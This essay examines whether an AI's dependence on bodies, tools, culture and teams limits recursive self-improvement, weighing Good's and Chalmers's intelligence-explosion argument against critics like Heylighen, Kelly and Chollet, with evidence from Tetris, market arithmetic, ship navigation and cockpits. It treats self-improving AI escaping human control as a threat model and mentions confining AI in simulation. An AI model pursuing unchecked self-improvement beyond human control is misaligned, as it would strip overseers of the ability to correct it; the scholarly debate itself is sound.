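# Situated and culturally embedded intelligence as a limit on self-improving AI

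## The claim and the argument it answers

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still, so that capability soon far exceeds the human level. It depends on recursive self-improvement, in which a system's output improves the system itself or its successor. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have defended the idea since the 1960s, and it underlies much of the worry that a single machine could escape human control.

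Some critics of the idea of self-improving AI think it wrongly locates intelligence in a single brain or program. People solve problems with the help of bodies, tools, language, colleagues and a large stock of inherited knowledge, and a brain cut off from all of that solves very little. If machines are in the same position, a program that rewrites its own code improves only one part of what makes it capable, and the other parts will hold it back. In this dispute, *context* means everything outside a single brain or program that its problem-solving draws on. Nearly everyone accepts that context matters, but they disagree about how low a limit it sets on self-improvement.

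### Good's argument and the seed AI

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He predicted that once the first one existed, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. Chalmers (2010) quotes the argument in full in *The Singularity*.

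The philosopher Chalmers spells out a step that Good takes quickly. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same. Chalmers also restates the argument with three grades of machine: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a catastrophe or a decision to stop interrupts the sequence.

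The argument requires that systems can be ranked by intelligence, which Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument. The gains must also not dwindle. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that if each gain is half the one before, then gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20, however many generations follow. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that the argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step, but conceded that one may still doubt whether a next machine with that gain will always be possible. Critics who stress context are, in effect, giving a reason for that doubt.

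A companion argument, which Chalmers traces to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, concerns speed. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are machines running on the faster chips, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process short of infinity. The calculation also counts only the time spent thinking. A chip factory takes years to build, and faster thinkers would still have to wait for it.

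Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. None had been built by then, but people continued to support the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad lists Solomonoff, Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among those who have defended it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, described a specific kind of system that could run this loop, the *seed AI*. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defined it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers build a mind that is complete but can be crude, and let it work on small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that they supply. Whatever it improves becomes partly its own work, and a later gain in general ability lets it go back and improve the same part again. Yudkowsky expected progress to be slow at first, with human programmers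 making nearly all the improvements. Later progress would depend on whether each round of changes revealed enough new ones to reach the next round. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes and admitted to having no idea where the process would become self-sustaining.

So even the seed AI depends at first on other people's work. Yudkowsky claims that it can outgrow this dependence, and he argues from a contrast with human history. Culture grew at an accelerating pace as people added to a stock of knowledge, while their brains stayed practically constant. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the system doing the improving, so we should not expect it to keep to culture's pace.

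The same history supports the opposing view equally well. If brains stayed the same while people went from stone tools to space flight, the growth must have come from something other than brains. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from techne, the wider ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. Intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has changed a great deal. People also differ more in techne than in intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg infer from this that machines would overtake human techne slowly, presumably because a wide range takes longer to cross.

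### The argument from context

The critics differ in emphasis, but their reasoning fits into four steps.

1. Human problem-solving depends on context.
2. The same holds for any intelligence, artificial ones included.
3. Improving one part of a system while its context stays fixed brings limited gains.
4. So a single system cannot bootstrap far beyond its context. (To bootstrap is to raise one's own capability mainly by one's own work, with little new input from outside.)

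The claim about humans can safely be extended to every intelligence if it means only that a learner needs something to learn from and an agent needs something to act on. It is much riskier to infer that a machine needs what a human child needs, in similar amounts.

Behind the premise about a fixed context there is some simple arithmetic, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a project needs, and that the rest goes on things that thinking cannot hurry. A machine that thinks *s* times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

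1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. If thinking takes half the time, unlimited thinking speed only doubles the pace. If thinking takes 98 percent of the time, the ceiling is a factor of fifty. Both gains are limited, but most people would call a fiftyfold gain an explosion. The formula also assumes that a better thinker goes through the same steps faster, but it might instead find a plan that needs fewer experiments.

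Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED, argued that thinking cannot speed up a very large part of progress. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. In his view, nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the body functions by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature does not contain the answer. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation helps to pick out promising paths, but a simulation runs faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out, and checking it against the real thing takes real time. Kelly then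 applied the point to AI itself, arguing that inventing new kinds of mind takes data and trial and error as well as cleverness.

This part of the essay has held up best, though its force varies with the field. It applies strongly to biology, where researchers must wait for cell cultures to grow, and less to mathematics, where a proof doesn't depend on the speed of a physical process. AI research falls in between, because its experiments are mostly training runs, which take time but can be shortened with more chips or a better algorithm.

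In the rest of the essay, Kelly argues against superhuman AI in general. Kelly holds that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. Kelly also argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no general-purpose mind will beat specialised ones at everything. Thought in silicon will differ from thought in living tissue, because the material affects what a mind can do in real time. And since no other physical quantity is infinite, intelligence presumably has a maximum too, perhaps not far above the human level. Kelly therefore expects a "Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", with many new kinds of mind, most of them unlike ours.

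Some of Kelly's argument is weak. Even if intelligence has a maximum, it could be well above the human level, and Yudkowsky had already remarked in 2002 that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the two were the same. Kelly also saw no sign that AI performance was growing exponentially or that general-purpose minds were on the way. That assessment dates from 2017, when the best systems each did one narrow job, and language models that translate, write programs and do mathematics have since made it outdated. Kelly did acknowledge the possibility of being wrong, put the chance of an intelligence explosion above zero, and expected AI to speed up science considerably.

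*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds Kelly's argument unconvincing. It says machines will almost certainly surpass people eventually, but it does not expect a singularity soon.

### Dependence, limit and dispersal

The argument from context mixes three separate claims. The *dependence claim* is that any intelligence needs a context in order to develop and work. The *limit claim* is the stronger claim that no single system can get far beyond what its context allows, however good its internal workings. The *dispersal claim* is that any great rise in intelligence will spread over many people, machines and institutions rather than occur in one system.

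The dependence claim is plainly true of surgeons. Without a hospital's anaesthetist, sterile instruments, blood bank and nurses, a skilled surgeon can do little more than a sensible neighbour with a first-aid kit. The surgeon also learned the trade from other surgeons, in other hospitals.

When the surgeon is back in an ordinary hospital, the fact that surgeons need hospitals does not show how good this surgeon can become. Two surgeons may share an operating theatre and a staff, and one of them may lose far fewer patients. One may introduce an operation that nobody there has done before, then persuade the managers to buy the equipment and train the nurses for it. That surgeon still needs a hospital every day but has gone well past what the hospital could do before, so the limit claim is false for this surgeon even though the dependence claim is true.

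Even a surgeon of superhuman skill, though, would have to wait as long as anyone for wounds to heal, and would need five years to find out whether an operation gives patients five more years. So there may well be a ceiling, but finding out how high it is requires identifying which specific delays limit the work.

If "what its context allows" covers everything that could ever turn out to be possible in that context, the limit claim is trivially true. To count against an intelligence explosion, it has to mean that present surroundings keep any single system fairly close to what people and their institutions can already do. The step from dependence to limit is disputed because showing that intelligence depends on its context doesn't establish how tightly that context limits it.

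Dispersal of intelligence across many systems is partly separate from the limit claim. If the limit claim is true, a great rise in intelligence has to happen in the wider system or not at all. But dispersal could also happen for more ordinary reasons, such as a dozen companies owning similar machines. It wouldn't guarantee a slow rise either, since many machines might change the world as fast as one would. The idea of dispersal also depends on our being able to tell one system from many. Yudkowsky suggested that the sharp line between individual and group may be peculiar to humans, who cannot copy thoughts and skills directly from one brain to another.

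### The main statements and the two replies

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), argued against Chalmers that intelligence is rooted in constant sensory and bodily exchange with the world. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only across a network of humans, computers and other technologies. François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library, published the best-known version of the argument in 2017. "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argues that an individual's environment puts a hard limit on how intelligent it can be. Yudkowsky answered the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), called the picture of one mind bootstrapping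 itself "almost certainly wrong", though they do expect an explosion among billions of people and even more AI agents.

Defenders of Good's argument mainly reply that AI can absorb culture and that it can build environments of its own. Both replies accept the dependence claim. Chalmers gave an early form of them in 2012, in answer to Heylighen and others. He argued that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the physical and cultural surroundings along with the mind. He granted that this would take more computing than simulating a brain alone, and his rough schedule for emulating a human brain allowed an extra century for the body and its environment.

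It has since become ordinary practice to train AI on human culture. Language models learn from an enormous written record, and Evans and colleagues describe them as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active", after the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for knowledge that accumulates without each person having to rediscover it. The program itself now contains part of the context. How much that weakens the limit claim depends on how much of human skill people have written down, and on whether a system that has learned what people know can go on to learn things that nobody knows yet.

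One reply to the premise that context stays fixed is to build new environments. A system that sets its own problems and checks its own answers can make the problems harder as it improves. This works well in games and mathematics, where the rules or a proof checker determine which answers are right. In other domains, Kelly's point about simulations applies. An artificial cell or economy leaves something out, and a system that trains inside it may learn to rely on the omission.

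## Bodies, tools and surroundings in human problem-solving

Someone assembling a bookcase often sorts the screws into piles before starting. This saves them from having to search for a screw or remember which length goes where, though it doesn't put any of the bookcase together. *Situated cognition* is the view that people's surroundings shape their thinking and that people do part of their thinking by using those surroundings. Its supporters point to habits like this one, in which a person changes something outside the head, looks at the result, and continues with an easier problem.

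Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call such moves *epistemic actions*. An epistemic action makes thinking easier by reducing how much a person has to remember, how many mental steps remain, or how likely a mistake is. A *pragmatic action* brings the person physically closer to a goal. For example, people leave a key in a shoe so they don't have to remember it, and they gather information by scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite. One action can serve both purposes, so it is often hard to prove that someone acted to make thinking easier.

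### Turning pieces in Tetris

Kirsh and Maglio chose the video game Tetris because it seemed an unlikely place to find epistemic actions. Shapes of seven kinds fall one at a time down a screen ten squares wide. To fill rows, the player can slide a piece sideways, turn it 90 degrees or drop it. At top speed a piece falls one square every tenth of a second, which leaves little time for wasted key presses.

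They compared real players with a standard account of skilled action, which they also built into a program called RoboTetris. The program encodes the piece and the contour below it, chooses a place, computes the shortest series of moves, and only then starts moving. Pieces arrive in random orientations, so a player who worked like this would turn a piece with four orientations 1.5 times on average. Real players turned their pieces more often and started earlier than the account predicts. Turning became frequent after about half a second and occasionally began within a tenth of a second, before the piece was fully on the screen. Hasty guesses about the final position do not explain this well, because a player who turns a piece too far needs up to three more key presses to correct it.

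Kirsh and Maglio concluded that Tetris players turn a piece to see whether it fits. A key press turns it in as little as 100 milliseconds, while they estimated that imagining the same quarter-turn takes 800 to 1,200. That estimate is shaky because it comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. Their reaction times, roughly 600 to 1,300 milliseconds, also include looking at both shapes and pressing a button, so the imagined turn can account for only part of them. Using the key is probably still faster, though by less than the estimate suggests, and the player doesn't have to hold an image in mind.

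Two other patterns are better evidence. When a piece enters the screen, only its lowest part shows, and turning it exposes the rest 150 to 300 milliseconds early. Players did this more often when the visible part could belong to several shapes and the starting column did not identify which one, yet none of them reported noticing that pieces start in different columns. In about 1 percent of drops, the player first slid the piece all the way to the wall and back, apparently to confirm the column by counting squares. That detour moves the piece away from its target, so it has no pragmatic use. It was more common before long drops, where the column is harder to judge by eye. Intermediate players normally dropped a piece from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 when they had made the check.

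Very good players seem to need less of this help. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 173 games by 59 people, most of them from tournaments at a fan convention. By their stricter measures, nobody who scored above 100,000 points used the wall check on more than 2 percent of pieces. In a game of more than a million points, one player turned only one of 1,281 pieces further than any placement could require. By looser measures, moderate players made more detours and extra turns than beginners or very good players did, which suggests that these moves may help people learn.

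The measures can miss turns made to compare shapes, because any turn towards the final orientation counts as ordinary. Wall checks, at 2 percent of pieces, were also no rarer than Kirsh and Maglio found. The two papers therefore disagree less about how often people make such moves than about what skilled players gain from them. Destefano and colleagues think people use whichever source of information takes less effort, and that practice makes the mental one easier to use.

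They also object to counting the early turn as a way of saving thought, because before the turn the player can't know which piece is coming and couldn't work it out by thinking. For the argument about self-improvement, it is useful to distinguish epistemic actions that *offload* work a better thinker could do internally from those that *discover* something the thinker doesn't know and could not work out. Greater intelligence can make offloading unnecessary, but it can only make discovery more efficient.

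### Arithmetic at the market stall

Surroundings can also help by prompting a person to use a method they have mastered. In Recife, Brazil, a boy of about twelve was asked the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. He knew that three cost 105, added another three to get 210, then went on to 315 and 350, instead of adding a zero to 35 as a schoolteacher would expect.

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, studied five street vendors, aged 9 to 15, who did sums all day. The interviewers posed as customers and asked 63 questions about real or possible purchases. Within a week, the same interviewers gave the children a formal test of 99 questions based on the earlier sums.

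| Setting | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purchases at the stall | 98.2% |
| Word problems in the formal test | 73.7% |
| Sums without any context | 36.8% |

The children scored lower on the formal test even though it always came second, when any benefit from practice should have raised their scores. Still, the study tested only five children, and one had spent just a year in school and had probably never learned multiplication there.

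At the stall, the children did the arithmetic themselves, without price tables or paper. They kept track of quantities of actual goods and multiplied by repeated addition. In the formal test, they had paper and pencil, tried to follow school routines, and mixed up the steps for adding and multiplying. Paper and pencil can reduce how much a person has to remember, but these children did worse with them because they had not learned to use them well.

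Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger study, *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Undercover buyers asked for awkward amounts, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and then paid with a 200-rupee note. In Delhi, between 96 and 99 percent of the children got each transaction right within two tries. Only 15 percent of them could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on a standard school test.

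Banerjee and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations. Reading was not the main obstacle, since only 11 percent of the children managed the division when they heard it aloud. Payment for correct answers made no difference at the market. The children had not merely memorised their prices, since 88 percent could work out the cost of their usual goods at a new price. But they did worse as problems moved further from their own trade, and the figure fell to 61 percent for two goods in unfamiliar units.

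The researchers also tested 471 schoolchildren who had no experience of selling and found the reverse. In Delhi, 56 percent of them could do the division. At a pretend market, though, only 51 to 69 percent worked out each amount due, even with pen, paper and unlimited time.

These results show that skill can stay tied to the setting in which someone acquired it, which is a reason not to assume that a machine that improves at one kind of work will improve at everything else. They are not yet evidence of a limit on how far such a machine can improve. The children lacked practice in moving between the two kinds of arithmetic, and Carraher and colleagues accepted that school methods may be richer and more powerful than street ones, but questioned whether teachers should start with school methods.

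### Whether tools are part of the mind

Experiments like these fit a wider reaction against the idea that people make a complete plan and then carry it out. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Suchman (1985) argued that plans derive from action in a particular situation rather than dictating it in advance. Suchman worked at Xerox and studied people struggling with a photocopier whose help program tried to infer their plans. The program could not follow them because it had very little access to what they were doing. In remarks quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman explains that a plan is useful but "doesn't literally get you from here to there". People have to apply it to whatever circumstances they meet.

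Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar view by building robots. Most mobile robots of the early 1980s used their sensors to build an internal model of the room, planned a route through it, and then moved. Brooks replaced the central model with layers of simple behaviour that ran at the same time. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards places to explore. The robot did not need to remember where a chair was if it could sense the chair and turn aside. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. The approach worked well for moving around, but it offers much less for tasks that depend on things out of sight, such as planning next week's experiment.

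The philosophers Clark and Chalmers took the idea further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a mind can literally include things outside the body. (Chalmers later defended Good's argument.) In one of their examples, three people play Tetris. One imagines turning a piece, another presses a button to turn it, and the third has a brain implant that turns it as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as thinking, they saw no good reason to exclude the button's work merely because it happens outside the skull.

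In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga and Otto each hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art and go to it. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, where he writes down useful information. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that their paper makes two claims, one about processing outside the brain and a more contentious one about beliefs outside it. The first claim matters more for problem-solving.

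Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes, and the heating responds to the strip, but only the strip bends. Likewise, Otto's notebook can constantly affect his thinking without doing any thinking itself. Adams and Aizawa also argued that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while the marks in a notebook mean something only because people agree on what they stand for.

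The limit claim does not depend on whether Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. If Otto can't find the museum without the notebook, losing it will stop him either way. Similarly, a self-improving program that needs a laboratory will be stopped if it loses access to one, whether or not the laboratory counts as part of its mind.

The extended view makes the limit claim harder to state. If regularly used tools belong to the mind, a program that builds itself better instruments has improved *itself*, and it is no longer clear what counts as its context. Taken far enough, the view might count much of the internet as part of a program with a fast connection. Joel Parthemore describes this kind of "cognitive bloat" as a common worry about the extended mind. Anyone arguing that a single system can't outgrow its surroundings therefore has a good reason to prefer Adams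 and Aizawa's more modest view, which keeps the system and its surroundings separate.

### Heylighen's brain in a vat

Heylighen used situated cognition to argue against the intelligence explosion. He compared an AI that tries to become superhuman by working on itself in isolation to a *brain in a vat*, a philosopher's imaginary brain kept alive in a tank without a body.

His argument of 2012 begins with what intelligence is for. An intelligent creature deals with problems in the world, and it gets better at this by acting, sensing what happens and correcting itself. The exchange has to be rich and continuous, because the world is full of details that no designer could list beforehand. A closed system has no such exchange. It can rearrange what it already holds, but it can't find out which rearrangements would work outside. So it will not reach superhuman intelligence by itself. A network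 of people and machines does have one, which is why Heylighen looked for superhuman intelligence there, in what he called the global brain. (Chollet later made a related point by imagining a human brain in an octopus's body.)

This is a good argument against a truly sealed system, at least for subjects where the answers depend on facts about the world. Someone might want to build such a system, since Chalmers had suggested confining early AI to a simulated world for safety. But a need for rich exchange does not establish a need for a network that includes humans, because a single machine with many cameras, instruments and robot arms would not be a brain in a vat.

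Chalmers made essentially this reply when he said that engineers could build in a body and a culture. He added that his argument does not assume that intelligence is only information-processing. He said critics could replace "intelligence" with "understanding" and the same reasoning would apply, because a system with more understanding could create one with more still. He complained that Heylighen, like several other sceptics, had expressed doubt without really engaging with the arguments for each premise.

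Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values could make self-improvement slow down and level off. Chalmers found this intriguing and treated it as a possible shortage of resources, which his argument allows for. But Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment. If so, an AI in a rich environment would avoid the problem.

Chalmers also appealed to the outside world in answering Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. He replied that the mathematics covers only what a computer can make from its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, a machine able to observe and manipulate them might use them to build something more powerful. Contact with the world could then remove a limit on self-improvement as well as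 impose one. No one knows whether nature contains such processes, but the reply is sound as a conditional claim.

Chalmers's reply refutes the claim that superhuman AI must be a network that includes people. It gives less support to the idea that progress would be fast, since a robot has to wait for physical processes just as people do. Such delays are compatible with Chalmers's argument, which allows decades for each stage, but they are a greater problem for anyone who expects the whole process to take days.

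### A program with sensors, tools and internet access

Most of the offloading that people do would not limit such a program. A computer can rotate a Tetris piece in memory almost instantly and store a long list of intermediate results without paper. AI agents still use their surroundings to think, for instance by keeping notes in files and running unfinished code to see where it fails. These are epistemic actions by Kirsh and Maglio's definition, but they take place inside a computer, at a computer's speed.

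Poor perception is an obstacle, but engineers can reduce it. The photocopier Suchman studied failed its users partly because it could not detect what they were doing, and a camera would have given it a great deal of that information. Heylighen's demand for a rich exchange with the world could be met in the same way, by adding sensors. A machine is not limited to human senses and could read from thousands of instruments at once.

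The example of the market children suggests that a program also needs practice, which is harder to provide than sensors or a web connection. A program may have every published rule of a trade and still do the work badly, as the schoolchildren did at the pretend stall. It has to try things in the setting itself and learn from the results, and this learning is slow or expensive when each trial is. Unlike the children of Kolkata and Delhi, however, machines don't each have to repeat the practice, because engineers can copy what one has learned to others.

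Self-improving AI would be most limited in making discoveries. The internet may hold answers that nobody has put together yet, but Kelly's point about the scientific literature, that some answers have to come from new experiments, applies to the internet too. A program without its own laboratory must pay someone who has one to run these experiments, and then depends on their equipment, schedule and consent.

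## Teams, ships and institutions that solve problems no member could

A program that hires a laboratory gets the help of a group of people who divide the work. Some jobs need a group even when one person understands the whole job, because too much has to happen at once. The *distributed cognition* approach treats a group of people and their instruments as one system that processes information. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it largely by watching sailors work out where their ship was.

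Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) gave two principles for distributed cognition. The first is that the parts of a thinking process belong together because of how they affect one another, even if they are in different places. The second is that the process can include events outside anyone's head, such as moving a marker on a dial. If groups can do things that their members can't, a machine that outperforms any one person may still be far behind people working together. This argument is weaker if a group's ability comes mostly from its most able member rather than from the way the group works.

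### Finding the ship's position

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats a ship's navigation team as a single computing system. The ship was a helicopter carrier to which he gives the pseudonym *Palau*. Hutchins was a civilian scientist in a US Navy laboratory when the project began in 1984, and he meant to study how individuals think at work. He realised how much of the thinking was shared only after his first period at sea.

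In open water, one person usually navigates alone. Hutchins (1993) points out in *Learning to navigate* that near a port there may be more to compute than one person can handle, so a team takes over. In *Review Symposium*, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe a team of up to ten people on the *Palau* who repeated the same cycle about every three minutes.

Two sailors stood outside, one on each side of the ship. Each had a telescopic sight with a scale showing its compass direction, or bearing. When the recorder on the bridge signaled by telephone, they read off the bearings of three landmarks. The recorder wrote each bearing in a log and repeated it aloud. The plotter then set it on a *hoey*, a protractor with a long arm, laid the arm across the landmark on the chart, and drew a pencil line. The ship had to be somewhere on that line. Meanwhile, another sailor measured the depth of the water,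 which the team could also compare with the chart.

Two bearing lines are enough to give a ship's position, but they cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong, so the plotter draws a third. All three would meet at one point if the bearings were perfect, but in practice they form a small triangle. Hutchins (2007) explains in *Enaction, imagination, and insight* that navigators trust a position less the larger its triangle is.

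The three-minute cycle also makes it easy to find the ship's speed. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, and 100 yards is almost exactly a twentieth of a nautical mile, so a ship that moves 1,500 yards in that time is travelling at 15 knots. The plotter spans the distance with a pair of dividers, holds them against the chart's scale of yards, and ignores the last two zeros. Hutchins reports that nearly all navigators know this rule but few know why it works. They can use it without repeating the reasoning of whoever invented it.

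An experienced navigator understands every step of the position-fixing cycle and could perform each one, but nobody can stand on both sides of the ship and at the chart table within the same three minutes. The team outperforms its best member because its members can work in different places at once. A computer with a camera on each side of the ship would not have this limit. Satellite receivers can now fix a position without a sighting team, although they depend on satellites that other people launch and maintain.

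### How the team caught its mistakes

When several people handle a number in turn, any of them can get it wrong. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed navigation teams on several ships. The teams made many errors but caught virtually all of them before the result left the team.

The triangle exposed some of the errors, and people noticed others by overhearing colleagues. The order of promotion also helped, because sailors began by taking bearings and moved on to jobs that used them. Anyone who received a doubtful number had usually done the job that produced it. The navy does not seem to have planned this. Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watched for mistakes. That improved checking but left one fewer skilled person to do the navigating.

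People in different jobs noticed different things. To the sailor at the sight, a bearing might be just three digits on a scale, but the plotter had to turn those digits into a direction on the chart, where a bad bearing was much easier to spot. Seifert and Hutchins suggested giving the sailors at the sights a display of the full circle of directions so they would catch more of their own errors.

This kind of checking is an ability of the group because it depends on several people seeing the work from different positions. Someone who has misread a scale usually cannot find the mistake by thinking harder about the number. A machine would need independent checks for the same reason, though it could get them from another instrument without involving a second mind.

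### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins was filming on the bridge when an engineering breakdown cut the *Palau*'s power as it entered a narrow channel, and the main gyrocompass failed. A gyrocompass points to true north, so the sailors had been able to read true bearings directly. Now they could only measure the angle between each landmark and the ship's bow. To get a true bearing (*TB*), the crew had to add four numbers:

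*TB* = *C* + *D* + *V* + *RB*

Here *C* is the ship's heading on the magnetic compass, and *RB*, the relative bearing, is the landmark's angle from the bow. The other two terms correct the compass reading. Variation, *V*, is the local difference between magnetic north and true north. Deviation, *D*, is the error caused by the ship's own magnetism, and it changes with the ship's heading.

The way a crew divides up this sum matters. While the ship holds its course, the compass heading and both corrections are the same for all three landmarks. Working out all three bearings from scratch takes nine additions per position, but adding the shared terms once reduces that to five. One person can also prepare the shared total while another deals with the landmarks.

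The crew searched rather chaotically for a way to organise the work before settling into a stable one. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, found that some changes were deliberate, but that the division of mental work arose as each person adapted to his immediate task. In retrospect, the result resembled what a good designer might have produced. Hutchins concluded that the organisation itself had discovered the solution before any of its members did.

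People can reach a sensible arrangement without anyone having it in mind, just as walkers who each take the easiest way across a field can wear a path. The crew arrived at a division of labour that no member had designed. But a good planner with a few quiet minutes could have worked out the same division, so this is not an example of a group finding a solution that no member could have designed.

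The crew also made a discovery that came from one man, the plotter. They had left deviation out of the first 38 lines they plotted after the failure. The correction on their heading was three degrees, enough to put a line about 100 yards off when the landmark is a nautical mile away. As the triangles got bigger, the plotter grew furious with them and started trying out changes on the chart. He swung the arm of the hoey slightly clockwise around one landmark, then around another, and each change would have made the triangle smaller.

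He then began to set the third bearing, 120 degrees, but stopped with a sharp breath. He went to check the deviation table posted by the magnetic compass and came back saying to "add three to everything". He plotted the lines again, and this time the triangle was small.

Hutchins speculates that the plotter still had the feeling of turning the arm clockwise when he looked at the scale, and so saw that a slightly larger number would help. If he is right, moving the arm was an epistemic action, like turning a Tetris piece to see whether it fits. Hutchins's 1995 analysis of the same incident left out the plotter's hands, and he later accepted that it could not explain the discovery.

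The plotter had the insight, but he got help from outside his head. The triangle showed him that something was wrong, and the table gave him a correction measured beforehand. Every navigator also learns about deviation in training, so he was remembering an old idea under pressure, and the case is weak evidence about how people find new ideas.

### How a cockpit remembers

An airliner's crew has to remember a few numbers accurately, because a mistake can be fatal. The aircraft must slow down to land, but at low speed its wings give too little lift unless the crew extends panels called slats and flaps. Each wing setting has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, gives the figures for a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 weighing 122,000 pounds:

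| Wing setting | Speed in knots |
|---|---|
| Slats and flaps retracted | 227 minimum |
| Slats extended | 177 minimum |
| Slats extended, flaps at 15 degrees | 152 minimum |
| Slats extended, flaps at 40 degrees | 128 for landing |

The crew looks up these speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is time to spare. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, opens a booklet to the card for that weight, and puts it where both pilots can see it. Each pilot then slides small markers called *speed bugs* to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting and the other pilot moves the lever. Both can see how close the needle is to the bug, so they no longer have to recall the numbers.

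An orange marker on the airspeed dial, called a bug, shows the target speed for the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points anywhere at it, the aircraft is within five knots of its target. Pilots check this by eye instead of subtracting one speed from the other. The engineers had chosen the width for a different reason. They wanted the bug to be easy to find but never cover more than one large mark on the scale.

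Hutchins argues that the whole cockpit does the remembering, and that the speed bugs (movable markers on the airspeed dials) change the pilots' task to comparing positions rather than improving their memories. The speeds appear on the card and on both dials, and the pilots also say them aloud, which gives the crew several chances to notice a mistake. Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to work out and set the approach speeds. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a later paper, accepts that studying the joint system was an advance on studying pilots separately, but finds that Hutchins's account still falls short of describing that system.

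Engineers largely solved the speed problem in advance by calculating the safe speeds and printing them on cards. The cards and speed bugs mostly spare the pilots work that a computer could do internally, and some airliners already had flight computers that displayed the approach speeds when Hutchins wrote. A computer would still benefit from having something else check its figures.

### Measuring the ability of groups

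A close study of one crew can show how its members work together, but not how much difference a brilliant member would make. To measure that, researchers need to compare many groups on the same tasks, and they have borrowed their method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians summarise this correlation as a general factor.

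Woolley, Chabris, Pentland and colleagues (2010) studied 699 people in 192 groups of two to five in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the rest, as individuals do, and in the first of two studies a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores. That factor also helped predict how well a group would do at a separate task, playing draughts against a computer.

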